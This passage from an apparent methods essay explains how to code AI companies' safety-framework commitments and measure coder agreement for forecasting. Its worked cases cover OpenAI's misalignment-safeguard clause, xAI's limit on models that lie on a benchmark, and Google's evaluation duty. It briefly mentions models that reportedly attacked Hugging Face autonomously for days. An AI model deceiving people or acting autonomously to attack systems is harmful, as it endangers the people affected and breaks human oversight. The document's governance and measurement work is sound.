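Coding each clause twice, once strictly and once leniently, keeps more of these cases. Of the readings a careful person could defend, the strict one puts the greatest duty on the company and the lenient one puts the least. If coders check 20 commitments and find 8 broken on the strict readings and 3 on the lenient ones, the rate of broken commitments is between 15% and 40%, and the 25-point gap comes entirely from wording. If both readings of a clause give the same answer, the question can resolve normally.

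The quality of the bounds depends on the list of readings, so coders should settle the list before the outcome is known. They should count a company's own interpretation only if the company published it before the question opened. Otherwise, a company could widen the range by announcing a new reading whenever that helped its case.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published its interpretation of the misalignment clause on 5 February 2026, the day it introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, since the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI also noted in the system card that the framework's wording "is ambiguous". It wrote that it had meant to require misalignment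 safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, and that it would make this more explicit in future versions.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It said the model had not shown long-range autonomy on substitute tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

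OpenAI's reading has some support in the table. The only harm in that row that involves a misaligned model is the one "in conjunction with" autonomy, and readers would naturally assume that a safeguard addresses the harm beside it. But another table in the framework has a row for long-range autonomy, where the planned response is to require a misalignment safeguards report if an autonomous model is High or Critical in any tracked category. If OpenAI is right, that row makes the cybersecurity entry almost redundant. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI could use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. This suggests that a finding of low autonomy belongs in the safeguards report and doesn't excuse the company from writing one.

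The strict reading therefore seems better, though not by enough to make the other unreasonable. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account for the Midas Project, cites two further commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who also conclude that the language was not ambiguous. All these readers knew by then what was at stake. The April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is better evidence because it appeared ten months before the dispute. Its summary of the High cybersecurity safeguards included those against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, followed by the word "probably". One reader is very little evidence, but the post suggests that the clause favoured the strict reading and left some doubt.

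Here is the clause with every code applied:

| Code | Entry |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Yes. The trigger is High capability alone, or High capability plus autonomy. |
| Vagueness | Yes. "Large-scale" has no sharp boundary, and neither does the "sufficiently minimize" test for the safeguards. |
| Missing parameter | Yes. OpenAI sets no test or score for long-range autonomy. |
| Discretion | Not in the verb, which is "Require". |
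| Depends on competitors | Yes, through the provision on other developers' releases. |
| Verb strength | 4, with a note that the column is headed "guidelines" |
| Who judges | The company |
| Strict reading | The duty applied, and OpenAI did not meet it. |
| Lenient reading | The duty did not apply if OpenAI was right about autonomy. Otherwise, cannot be determined (hidden facts). |

The strict code is based largely on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this monitoring was not adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The clause concerns use inside the company, so a coder who looked only at the public release would be checking the wrong event.

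The lenient code is less certain because it depends on whether the model was autonomous, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for that. The evidence in its system card is mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks, and a US government centre found the model still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the security lab Irregular reported that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of long, multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided.

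Suppose a question in January 2026 had asked whether OpenAI would use a model internally without misalignment safeguards that its framework required. One forecaster says 30% and another says 70%. On the strict reading, the outcome is 1 and their Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.09. On the lenient reading, if the resolver accepts OpenAI's finding, the outcome is 0 and the scores swap. The resolver's choice of reading would decide which forecaster looks more skilled, even if both expected the same events.

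New facts can make two readings of a policy lead to the same result even if its wording doesn't change. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July reportedly operated on their own for days. If that counts as long-range autonomy, the misalignment safeguards were required under either reading. The remaining dispute is about OpenAI's conduct, specifically whether it had them in place.

### xAI's 50% limit

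Even a precise numerical limit can leave room for dispute about which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because this was a coding model. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater for agents that act on their own, as coding models often do.

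The score was 21.9 points over the limit of 50, more than any plausible test error could explain, so the dispute was only about which models the limit covered. In the coding scheme, the clause gets "no" for vagueness and "anyone with public evidence" for the judge, since outsiders can compare a published score with 50. It gets "yes" for a missing parameter, assuming xAI had not written an exemption into the framework. The strict reading applies the limit to every model, so the commitment is coded as broken, while the lenient reading applies it only to general-purpose chat models, so the commitment is coded as "not applicable".

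The strict reading is much stronger here than in OpenAI's case. A limit on deploying models naturally covers all of them, and a company that wants an exemption can write one. Still, a forecaster who had asked "Will xAI release a model that scores above 50% on MASK?" would have avoided the argument, because that question uses xAI's number but doesn't depend on which models xAI thinks the limit covers.

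Measurement became important when xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just below the limit. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, a score near 49% has a standard error of about 1.6 points from chance alone, so a second run could easily land above the limit. Coders would also have to check what the percentage counts. Gallagher calls the 49% an "honesty rate" but places it just below the limit, which makes sense only if it is the share of lies. A codebook entry for a numerical limit should name the models covered, the version of the test, who runs it, and whether a high score is good or bad.

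### Google's "material increase in performance"

Google's framework commits the company to run new risk evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on reasoning. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

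"Material" is a vague word, but anyone who thinks performance on such puzzles counts at all would call a rise of 53.5 points material. Part of the rise may come from Deep Think's longer reasoning, since the 31.1% is the ordinary model's score, and a fairer comparison would use the previous Deep Think. Google did not rely on the word's vagueness, however. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said it had also run further safety evaluations, which had shown Deep Think to be safe enough for release.

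Seven days after the update, Google launched a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card. Gallagher infers from the timing that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google hasn't confirmed this, but if it's true, Google's first reply was wrong.

Google's two replies need separate codes. The first concerns whether a new version of a mode falls within scope as a model update. On the strict reading it does, because users got a system that could do much more. The second concerns whether Google ran the required evaluations. The clause, as Gallagher quotes it, requires Google to evaluate but not to publish the results, so the lack of public evaluations doesn't establish a breach. If Google ran the additional evaluations before launch, it kept the commitment even on the strict reading, but outsiders have only a spokesperson's word that it did. The right code is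 therefore "cannot be determined (hidden facts)".

### The case for leaving companies room

There are good reasons for companies to write some clauses that coders cannot code. Dean Ball, an AI policy commentator whose view Gallagher summarises, argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so SB 53 is arguably better for not prescribing any. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while so much is technically uncertain. They suggest that current frameworks work better for helping companies learn than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

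Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, makes a more troubling argument. He defended the company's decision to drop its commitment to pause by saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. But if a firm clause makes a company reluctant to admit that it has crossed a threshold, coders will have worse evidence to work with, even though the clause itself is easier to code. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that it was, and it might have been slower to do so if the label had carried an automatic, heavy penalty.

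A company may do more than its weakly worded policy requires. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, although its evidence that Astra might be Critical was still preliminary and it had not yet formally designated the model. Verb strength measures what a company has committed to do, so verb codes are a poor substitute for forecasts of what it will do.

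Gallagher objects to the case for flexibility because companies now both write the rules and judge whether they have kept them. Auditors would not help much if the rules were hollow, since they would only confirm compliance. She points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar arrangement could keep the technical detail flexible while moving the judgment out of the company. In the codebook, terms such as "sufficiently minimize" would still be vague, but the code for who judges would change from the company to a named outside body, and a forecast question could resolve on that body's published decision.

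## Measuring agreement between coders

The table for GPT-5.3-Codex contains one coder's answers to nine questions about a single clause. Before anyone uses answers like these to score a forecast, someone should check whether a second coder using the same codebook would give the same answers. The usual test is to have two or more people code the same units independently and then compare their codes.

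### Why raw agreement misleads

Raw agreement is the share of units to which both coders gave the same code, and some of it is due to chance. Two coders who ignore the text and each say yes to half the clauses at random will agree on about 50% of them. If each says yes to only 5% at random, they will agree on about 90.5%, because both say no 0.95 × 0.95 of the time and both say yes 0.05 × 0.05 of the time. So whether 90% agreement is evidence of careful reading depends on how common yes is.

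Many agreement coefficients correct for this with the same formula:

coefficient = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate *C*.

For Cohen's kappa with yes/no codes, *C* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of units that the first and second coders code yes. With more categories, *C* is the product of the two coders' shares for each category, summed over all categories. Kappa is for two coders who have both coded every unit.

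### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ = Σ *o*(*c*,*k*) δ²(*c*,*k*) / *n*

*D*ₑ = Σ *n*(*c*) *n*(*k*) δ²(*c*,*k*) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Both sums run over every pair of categories *c* and *k*, in both orders.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *D*ₒ, *D*ₑ | Observed disagreement, and the disagreement expected by chance |
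| *n* | The number of codes that have a partner, meaning another coder's code for the same unit |
| *n*(*c*) | How many of those codes are *c* |
| *o*(*c*,*k*) | How often one coder's *c* meets another's *k* in the same unit. If *m* coders coded a unit, each of its pairs counts 1/(*m* − 1). |
| δ²(*c*,*k*) | The penalty for confusing *c* with *k*. It is 0 if they are the same, and 1 if they differ and the categories have no order. |

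For two coders and yes/no codes, this simplifies to α = 1 − (*n* − 1) × *o*(yes,no) / (*n*(yes) × *n*(no)). In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers judge ten items and agree on six. Of their 20 codes, 14 are no and 6 are yes, so alpha is 1 − 19 × 4 / (14 × 6) = 0.095, which means their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

On an ordered scale, confusing neighbouring grades should count less than confusing distant ones. Krippendorff measures the distance between two grades, *c* and *k*, by how many codes lie between them. He adds up the codes in every grade from *c* to *k*, subtracts half of those in *c* and half of those in *k*, and squares the result. In his larger example, four observers use grades 1 to 5, which occur 9, 13, 10, 5 and 3 times. Before squaring, the distance from grade 1 to grade 2 is 9 + 13 − 11 = 11, and from grade 1 to grade 3 it is 9 + 13 + 10 − 9.5 =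 22.5, so after squaring the second confusion counts about four times as much as the first. Alpha rises from 0.743 when the grades are treated as unordered to 0.815 when they are treated as ranks, because most of the disagreements are between neighbours.

Researchers should choose how to weight kappa before they see the codes, since the choice can change the result substantially. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters graded seven items in a taxonomy of AI governance measures on a four-point scale. Kappa was 0.74 when disagreements were weighted by the squared distance between grades, 0.63 when weighted by the plain distance, and 0.53 when unweighted. The raters' brief had specified squared distances in advance, so nobody could pick the highest figure afterwards.

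Alpha can also be calculated when some codes are missing. In Krippendorff's larger example, 7 of the 48 possible codes are missing, and one more is dropped because it is the only code for its unit, leaving 40. "Cannot be determined" should be its own category, not a missing code. A coder who writes "hidden facts" has made a judgment, and disagrees with a colleague who writes "broken". Treating "hidden facts" as missing would delete that disagreement and usually raise alpha. A code should be left blank only if the coder never looked at the unit.

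### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 for data in which one answer dominates. It uses the general formula above with a different chance term:

*C* = Σ π(*k*)(1 − π(*k*)) / (*K* − 1)

*K* is the number of categories, and π(*k*) is the share of all coders' codes that fall in category *k*. With yes/no codes this is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of yes. With more than two coders, *A* becomes the share of coder pairs that agree, averaged over the units, as in *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025).

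When yes and no are equally common, chance agreement is about 0.5 under both kappa and AC1. As yes becomes rare, it rises towards 1 under kappa and falls towards 0 under AC1. The two coefficients are therefore similar for balanced codes but can lead to opposite conclusions about rare ones.

### Two scorers and 480 yes/no judgments

When Wang and colleagues checked 16 companies against the White House commitments, two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which they describe as "substantial agreement". They report no chance-corrected figure such as kappa. On the Landis and Koch scale, which most readers will have in mind, "substantial" means a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80.

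Calculating kappa requires each scorer's share of yes codes, which the study does not report. If each scorer coded yes at about the same rate as in the final scores (52.3% in the preprint), chance agreement *C* is 0.523² + 0.477² = 0.501, and kappa is (0.756 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), or about 0.51. Alpha and AC1 are also about 0.51 because yes and no codes are nearly balanced. A kappa of 0.51 is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale.

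The assumption has a limited effect, because kappa could not have been higher than 0.54 whatever the two scorers' yes rates were. Scorers who differ on only 24.4% of pairs can't have yes rates more than 24.4 points apart, so *C* can't be below 0.47. Kappa could have been lower, however. If both scorers had said yes 70% of the time, it would be 0.42.

The shortcut also works on a study that did publish kappa. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten AI developers on 100 yes/no indicators of how much they disclose. Its two scorers agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 developer-indicator pairs, with a kappa of 0.67. The average final score was 37 out of 100, and if we use 37% as both scorers' yes rate, the shortcut gives a kappa of 0.68.

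The published version of the White House study keeps the preprint's 363 agreements, its kappa of 0.51 and the word "substantial". The average final score rises from 52.3% to 53.3%, a net gain of five yes codes among the 480. Three leading companies have lower totals than in the preprint, with Microsoft falling from 83.3% to 73.3%. The preprint's average for the group that includes them already fits the lower totals, so this looks more like a corrected error than a revised judgment.

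### One shared yes in a hundred clauses

Many of the events that people forecast are rare, such as breaches and withdrawn commitments. Suppose two coders look for broken promises in 100 clauses:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 1 | 4 |
| **First coder: no** | 4 | 91 |

The two coders agree on 92 of 100 clauses. Each says yes to 5%, so kappa's chance term is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.16. Alpha is also 0.16. AC1's chance term is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) / 0.905 = 0.91. On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement is "slight" by kappa and alpha but "almost perfect" by AC1.

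| Figure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92% | How often do the coders give a clause the same code? |
| Agreement on yes | 20% | When one coder finds a breach, how often does the other find it too? |
| Kappa, alpha | 0.16 | How much better do they do than people who guess at the same yes rate? |
| AC1 | 0.91 | How much better than chance do they do, if chance explains little of their agreement on the common answer? |

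Agreement on yes is twice the number of shared yeses divided by the total number of yeses from both coders, which here is 2 / 10. It is often the most useful of these figures for a forecaster. If a question asks whether a company will break one particular promise and a single coder records a breach, there is a one-in-five chance that the other coder would have recorded it too. On a question about the number of breaches, the coders would give the same answer, five, even though they mostly recorded breaches of different clauses.

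Methodologists have argued over such cases for decades. Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from every code, as if the coders had assigned all of them at random. Kraemer and colleagues (2002) argue instead that high reliability is hard to reach when nearly all the cases are alike. On their view the low kappa is correct, because a set of clauses with hardly any breaches gives coders little chance to show that they can recognise one. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) presents both views. According to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), Konstantinidis and colleagues found in simulations that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. But Vach and Gerke stress that AC1 uses a different model of chance, so replacing kappa with it changes the quantity being measured.

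Some of the evidence for AC1 is weaker than it looks. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared coefficients on a million two-by-two tables and concluded that kappa is a poor estimator and AC1 a good one. Its benchmark was a coefficient called G, which for yes/no codes equals twice the raw agreement minus 1. G ignores how rare yes is, so kappa, which corrects heavily for rarity, was bound to do badly against it.

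AC1's chance term with yes/no codes never exceeds 0.5, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this holds even if some raters answer completely at random. The coders at the start of this section, who said yes to 5% of clauses without reading them, would get an AC1 of about 0.90, while the coders in the table get 0.91. Kappa does separate them, giving 0 for the random coders and 0.16 for the coders in the table. AC1 alone is close to useless for deciding whether to trust a recorded breach. It is more informative about how often two people would code an ordinary clause the same way.

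If only one coder gives every unit the same code, chance agreement equals observed agreement and kappa is exactly 0, however often the other coder agrees. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, kappa dropped to 0.000 in some subsets for this reason, while raw agreement and AC1 stayed high. If both coders use the same single code throughout, kappa is 0 divided by 0 and therefore undefined. Printing the four counts from the two-by-two table avoids most of the argument over which coefficient to report, because readers can calculate any they prefer.

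### Where the cut-offs come from

The usual cut-offs for alpha come from Krippendorff's textbook. Researchers treat 0.8 or more as good, 0.667 to 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions, and anything lower as too unreliable to use. For kappa, most people cite Landis and Koch, who in 1977 labelled values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, but recommended them as a guideline.

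*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate AI agents, argues that the Landis and Koch scale has "no special authority" outside the behavioural sciences it came from. The paper proposes an alpha of at least 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 where a score decides on deployment or compliance. Those thresholds are conventions too, although it is sensible to base them on the consequences of a mistake. Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023), in *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*, found benchmarks from 0.60 to 0.90 in use. They recommend 0.8 based on simulations of a computer learning from imperfect codes, so some evidence supports that threshold, but for a different purpose.

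The same cut-off can also be far harder to meet for one question than for another. If yes and no are equally common, two coders can disagree on 10 clauses in 100 and still have an alpha of 0.8. If yes makes up 5% of the codes, they must disagree on fewer than two in 100 to reach 0.8. Labels made for kappa don't carry over to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the Landis and Koch scale to AC1 because the two coefficients' values aren't comparable.

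For forecasting, a reasonable target is a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8 on the indicator that resolves the question. If alpha is below 0.667, the question probably needs rewriting. A team that reports "substantial agreement" should also name the coefficient it used and give its value, since the phrase alone could describe different values of different coefficients.

### Intervals, sample size and separate indicators

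A coefficient from a small sample is a rough estimate, and the bootstrap shows how much it could vary. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the coded units, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the coefficient. It does this perhaps 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which used two language models to label research papers, applied the bootstrap to each label and reported raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together.

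In the example of 100 clauses, kappa is above 0 only because of the one clause that both coders marked yes. A resample leaves that clause out with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and kappa is then 0 or negative. The 95% interval therefore extends below 0, so the coders have not shown that they agree more often than they would by chance. For the White House study, a rough calculation gives an interval for kappa of 0.43 to 0.59. That calculation treats the 480 pairs as independent, but a scorer who misreads one company's documents will probably get several of its indicators wrong. Resampling whole companies would account for these related errors and would probably give a wider interval.

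With balanced yes/no codes and 90% agreement, two people need to code about 100 units to distinguish a kappa of 0.8 from 0.667, because the confidence interval is then about 0.68 to 0.92. In a medical study, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, the calculated sample size was 59 cases for a 90% chance of showing that kappa was above 0.50. If yes occurs 5% of the time, 59 clauses would contain about three yeses, far too few to estimate kappa usefully. Seven units are almost always too few. *Beyond Training* reports five exact matches in seven alongside its weighted kappa, because one changed rating moves that kappa by about 0.13.

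When yes codes are rare, the number of yeses matters more for measuring agreement than the number of units coded. The team can give the second coder every clause that the first coded yes, mixed with a random sample of the others. The second coder must not know which clauses are which, and the team must weight the results back to the original proportions. For a scorecard of a dozen companies, coding everything twice is simpler.

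Teams should also report agreement for each indicator separately. Krippendorff designed alpha to assess one variable at a time, and pooling indicators can make agreement look better than it is. For example, two coders might say yes to 90% of companies on an indicator that most companies meet and 10% on one that few meet, choosing the companies at random. They would agree 82% of the time on each indicator, the rate expected by chance, so kappa would be 0 for both. Pooling the two would make yes half of all the codes, which would lower chance agreement to 50% and raise kappa to 0.64, even though the coders distinguished only between the indicators and not between companies.

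This could affect the White House figure of 0.51, since every company met one of the 30 indicators and none met another. With only 16 companies, a separate coefficient for each indicator would be very imprecise, so listing how many of the 16 pairs of codes matched for each indicator would be enough. The list would also show whether the 117 disagreements are concentrated in a few vague indicators, which a question writer could then avoid.

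### Agreement reached by discussion

After independent scoring, Wang and colleagues discussed each disagreement among all the authors until they settled on a score. Discussion is a good way to produce final scores because it can bring out a document that one scorer missed. But the resulting agreement can't show that the scoring is reliable, because the discussion continues until everyone agrees. The scorers may have agreed only because one deferred to a more senior colleague or because both got tired of arguing.

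The evidence of agreement comes from the codes that coders assign before they discuss them. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, the researchers calculated all their coefficients before resolving differences. Researchers can also test the discussion process by having a second team code the same units and hold its own discussions, then comparing the two teams' final scores. This doubles the work, but a team could do it for a sample.

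A high coefficient from independent coding doesn't rule out errors that the coders share. Oschatz and colleagues simulated five coders labeling items with known correct answers. When the coders had the same bias, their codes were less accurate at every level of alpha, and the bias couldn't be detected from alpha. Coders who wrote a rubric together are likely to share biases, and so are coders who follow a codebook with a bad definition.

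Keeping only the cases everyone agrees on makes this worse. In the same simulation, a classifier trained and tested on unanimous cases seemed more accurate than it was, because the hard cases had been removed. With an alpha of 0.4 and shared errors, its apparent F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was on average 0.15 to 0.2 too high. Forecast organisers would run a similar risk if they annulled every question their resolvers disagreed on.

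### What AI scorecards report

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has published the agreement between its scorers in every edition. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports 85.3%, with 206 disagreements in 1,400 pairs of scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.4%, with 138 disagreements in 1,300. Neither gives kappa, although the first edition did. The kappa estimates in the table below use the average final score as both scorers' yes rate, as before. The 2024 companies disclosed more information after the first scoring, so the yes rate in that scoring was probably lower than the final average. However, any rate from 40% to 60% gives a kappa of 0.69 to 0.71.

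| Scorecard | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023 | 85.2% | 0.67, reported |
| *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 85.3% | about 0.70, estimated |
| Wan and colleagues, 2025 | 89.4% | about 0.78, estimated |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 75.6% | about 0.51, estimated |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Not reported | No basis for an estimate |

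Stelling and colleagues' reviewers started from the first scorer's grades, so there is no second independent set of scores to compare. The published reasons don't show how often a second scorer would have chosen the same grade.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) averages letter grades from a panel of seven, keeps the individual grades confidential and reports no measure of agreement. Averaging can hide strong disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and alpha was slightly below 0 for empathy and −0.20 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers. They disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, mainly because they followed different clinical frameworks. Averaging their ratings would have suggested a moderate verdict that perhaps none of them held. The institute could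 test for such disagreement without naming anyone by calculating alpha, which works with ordered grades and with reviewers who skip some domains.

A team can calculate reliability only if it has kept each rater's scores. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) has no reliability figure because the individual scores were not kept. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024) offer a free online calculator for Krippendorff's alpha.

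Even with the better scorecards, how a forecast resolves can depend on who does the scoring. The 138 disagreements in the 2025 transparency index average about 11 per company on a 100-point scale. In the White House study, the 117 disagreements average about 7 of each company's 30 indicators, or 24 percentage points. Some of these would cancel out in a company's total, but a question such as "Will Meta score above 65%?" could still resolve differently depending on which scorer had worked alone.

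## Choosing coders: trained people, crowds, experts and language models

The choice of coders can determine how a forecast resolves, so it is part of designing the question. Coders can be people trained on one codebook, crowds of untrained online workers, panels of experts, or language models. Political scientists have tested all four, mostly on election programmes, and researchers now also use language models to code AI laws and policies.

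### Trained coders

The Manifesto Project trains its coders on a test text and then gives them whole manifestos to code alone. Nearly every text in the dataset has been coded only once, by a single coder. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, tested how much the data might differ if someone else had coded the texts.

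In an online test, coders whom the project had already trained recoded extracts from manifestos. The units were already marked, so the coders only had to choose a category for each. The median kappa between a coder and the agreed master coding was 0.43 for a British extract, with 17 coders, and 0.54 for a New Zealand one, with 12. In *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, Li and Fang (2026) recalculated the results from the released codes and found that a coder matched the master coding, on average, on 47% of the 107 British units and 60% of the 72 New Zealand units.

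The project used the extracts in its instructions, so some coders may have seen them before, which would make these figures too high. But the coders were volunteers and may have taken less care than they would in a paid job. The master coding is only one reading of the text, and some of the "errors" are probably defensible alternatives.

Mikhaylov and colleagues estimated how often coders misclassified units from each category, and concluded that the project should simplify its scheme considerably. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), a team that included Mikhaylov and both colleagues, later blamed such errors on the scheme's complexity and the uncertain boundaries between many of its categories, in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*. Li and Fang list two pairs of categories that are often confused: support for free markets with support for market regulation, and equality with welfare expansion.

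The New Zealand extract contains the sentence "We do not accept unemployment as a balancing factor in economic management". The master coding puts it under support for labour groups, but a coder could just as easily choose economic goals, which the master coding uses two units earlier for the party's support for full employment.

Such choices affect the project's best-known product, a left–right score that subtracts the percentage of units in 13 left-wing categories from the percentage in 13 right-wing ones. The other 30 categories don't count. Labour groups is a left-wing category, economic goals is neutral, and economic orthodoxy is right-wing. In a text of 72 units, moving that one sentence out of labour groups raises the score by 1.4 points if it goes to economic goals and by 2.8 if it goes to economic orthodoxy.

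Coding errors can also push scores towards the centre. On one test text, the master coding gave a left–right score of 25.2, but the test coders' median score was 5.96, according to Benoit's slides. If coders code half the units correctly and scatter the rest evenly over all 56 categories, the errors add equally to the left and the right, and the score falls by half. Here it fell by about three-quarters, so the mistakes probably also leaned to the left.

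The project's own reliability figure can fail to reflect such errors. It is the correlation between a coder's category percentages on the training text and the master's (Benoit 2011, *Day 3*). If a coder puts a sentence about equality under welfare and a sentence about welfare under equality, both codes are wrong, but the percentages still match the master's exactly.

When each text is coded only once, users of the dataset can't tell which scores depend on who did the coding. Li and Fang found 590 cases in their sample where a manifesto repeated a sentence word for word. In 161 of them, or 27%, the copies had different codes. Context can justify a difference, but in some of these cases one person probably made different choices on different pages.

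Benoit and colleagues consider it unrealistic to recode the whole collection of nearly 4,000 manifestos many times. *CMP Random Error Estimates*, a page run by the project's critics, instead offers a standard error for each party and election, and recommends that researchers include these in any analysis. The size of the error is still in dispute. McDonald and Budge, in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, argue that one of the two existing estimates strongly overstates the data's reliability and the other understates it. Coding a random sample of manifestos a second time would have made this dispute much easier to settle.

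In AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, one annotator decides which of 77 codes apply to each document and a second reviews the document in full, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. The two then discuss any disagreements. This should catch many mistakes, but like the reviews of Stelling and colleagues' scores, it doesn't produce a second, independent set of codes. The archive could create one by having the second annotator code a random tenth of the documents before seeing the first annotator's work.

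Trained coders may also drift from the codebook as they develop their own habits. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes how a team checked for this among coders marking up AI policy texts. Coders first completed 30 practice items, and the team rewrote the rules wherever agreement was low. During the main work, 5% of each coder's assignments were items with settled answers, and the coders didn't know which ones.

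### Crowds

Benoit and colleagues tested whether many untrained readers could replace a few experts. They used all 18,263 sentences from 18 British manifestos, covering three parties and six elections from 1987 to 2010. They judged it impossible to explain the project's 56 categories clearly to a worldwide online workforce, so they wrote a much simpler scheme. Readers decided whether each sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither, and then placed the economic and social ones on a five-point scale.

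Four to six experts, political science faculty and graduate students, coded every sentence. Crowd workers got the same instructions but saw the sentences in random order, with two sentences of context on either side and no party name. They made 215,107 judgments, and the average per sentence ranged from 5 to 44 across manifestos.

The workers were paid by the task, so they had a reason to rush or cheat. They first had to pass a test made of sentences that the experts had labelled unanimously. More of these sentences made up about 10% of the job, along with others that contained an exact instruction on which label to choose, to catch anyone who wasn't reading. An earlier experiment had found that an entry test improved the results a lot, but a harder one did not improve them further.

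The same six experts coded 5,444 sentences from the 1987 and 1997 manifestos and agreed unanimously on the policy area of only 35%. Benoit and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two coders) of 0.93 for policy area, but their own table of counts doesn't support it. By that table, two experts picked at random agree on 68% of sentences, and kappa is about 0.46.

Averaging over whole manifestos removed much of this noise. The experts' average economic scores correlated at 0.91 with separate surveys of other experts on where the parties stood, and their social scores at about 0.8. The crowd's averages were also close to the experts', and Bit by Bit's *Crowd-coding of political manifestos*, a textbook account, describes the two as in "remarkable agreement".

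Averaging works only if workers' mistakes go in different directions. If each worker has a 70% chance of coding a clause correctly and the workers err independently, a majority of five is right 84% of the time and a majority of 15 is right 95% of the time. But if the wording misleads most people, so that each worker has only a 40% chance of being right, adding workers makes the result worse. A majority of five is then right 32% of the time, and a majority of 15 only 21%.

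Legal and corporate texts contain many clauses like this because their defined terms can have unusual meanings. A worker who sees "severe harm" with two sentences on either side won't know that OpenAI's framework gives the phrase its own definition. Crowds are therefore a reasonable choice for estimating the average tone of a thousand policy documents, but a poor one for deciding whether one clause applies. They are also much less appealing as a cheap option now that recent language models agree with trained readers more often than crowd workers do.

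### Expert panels

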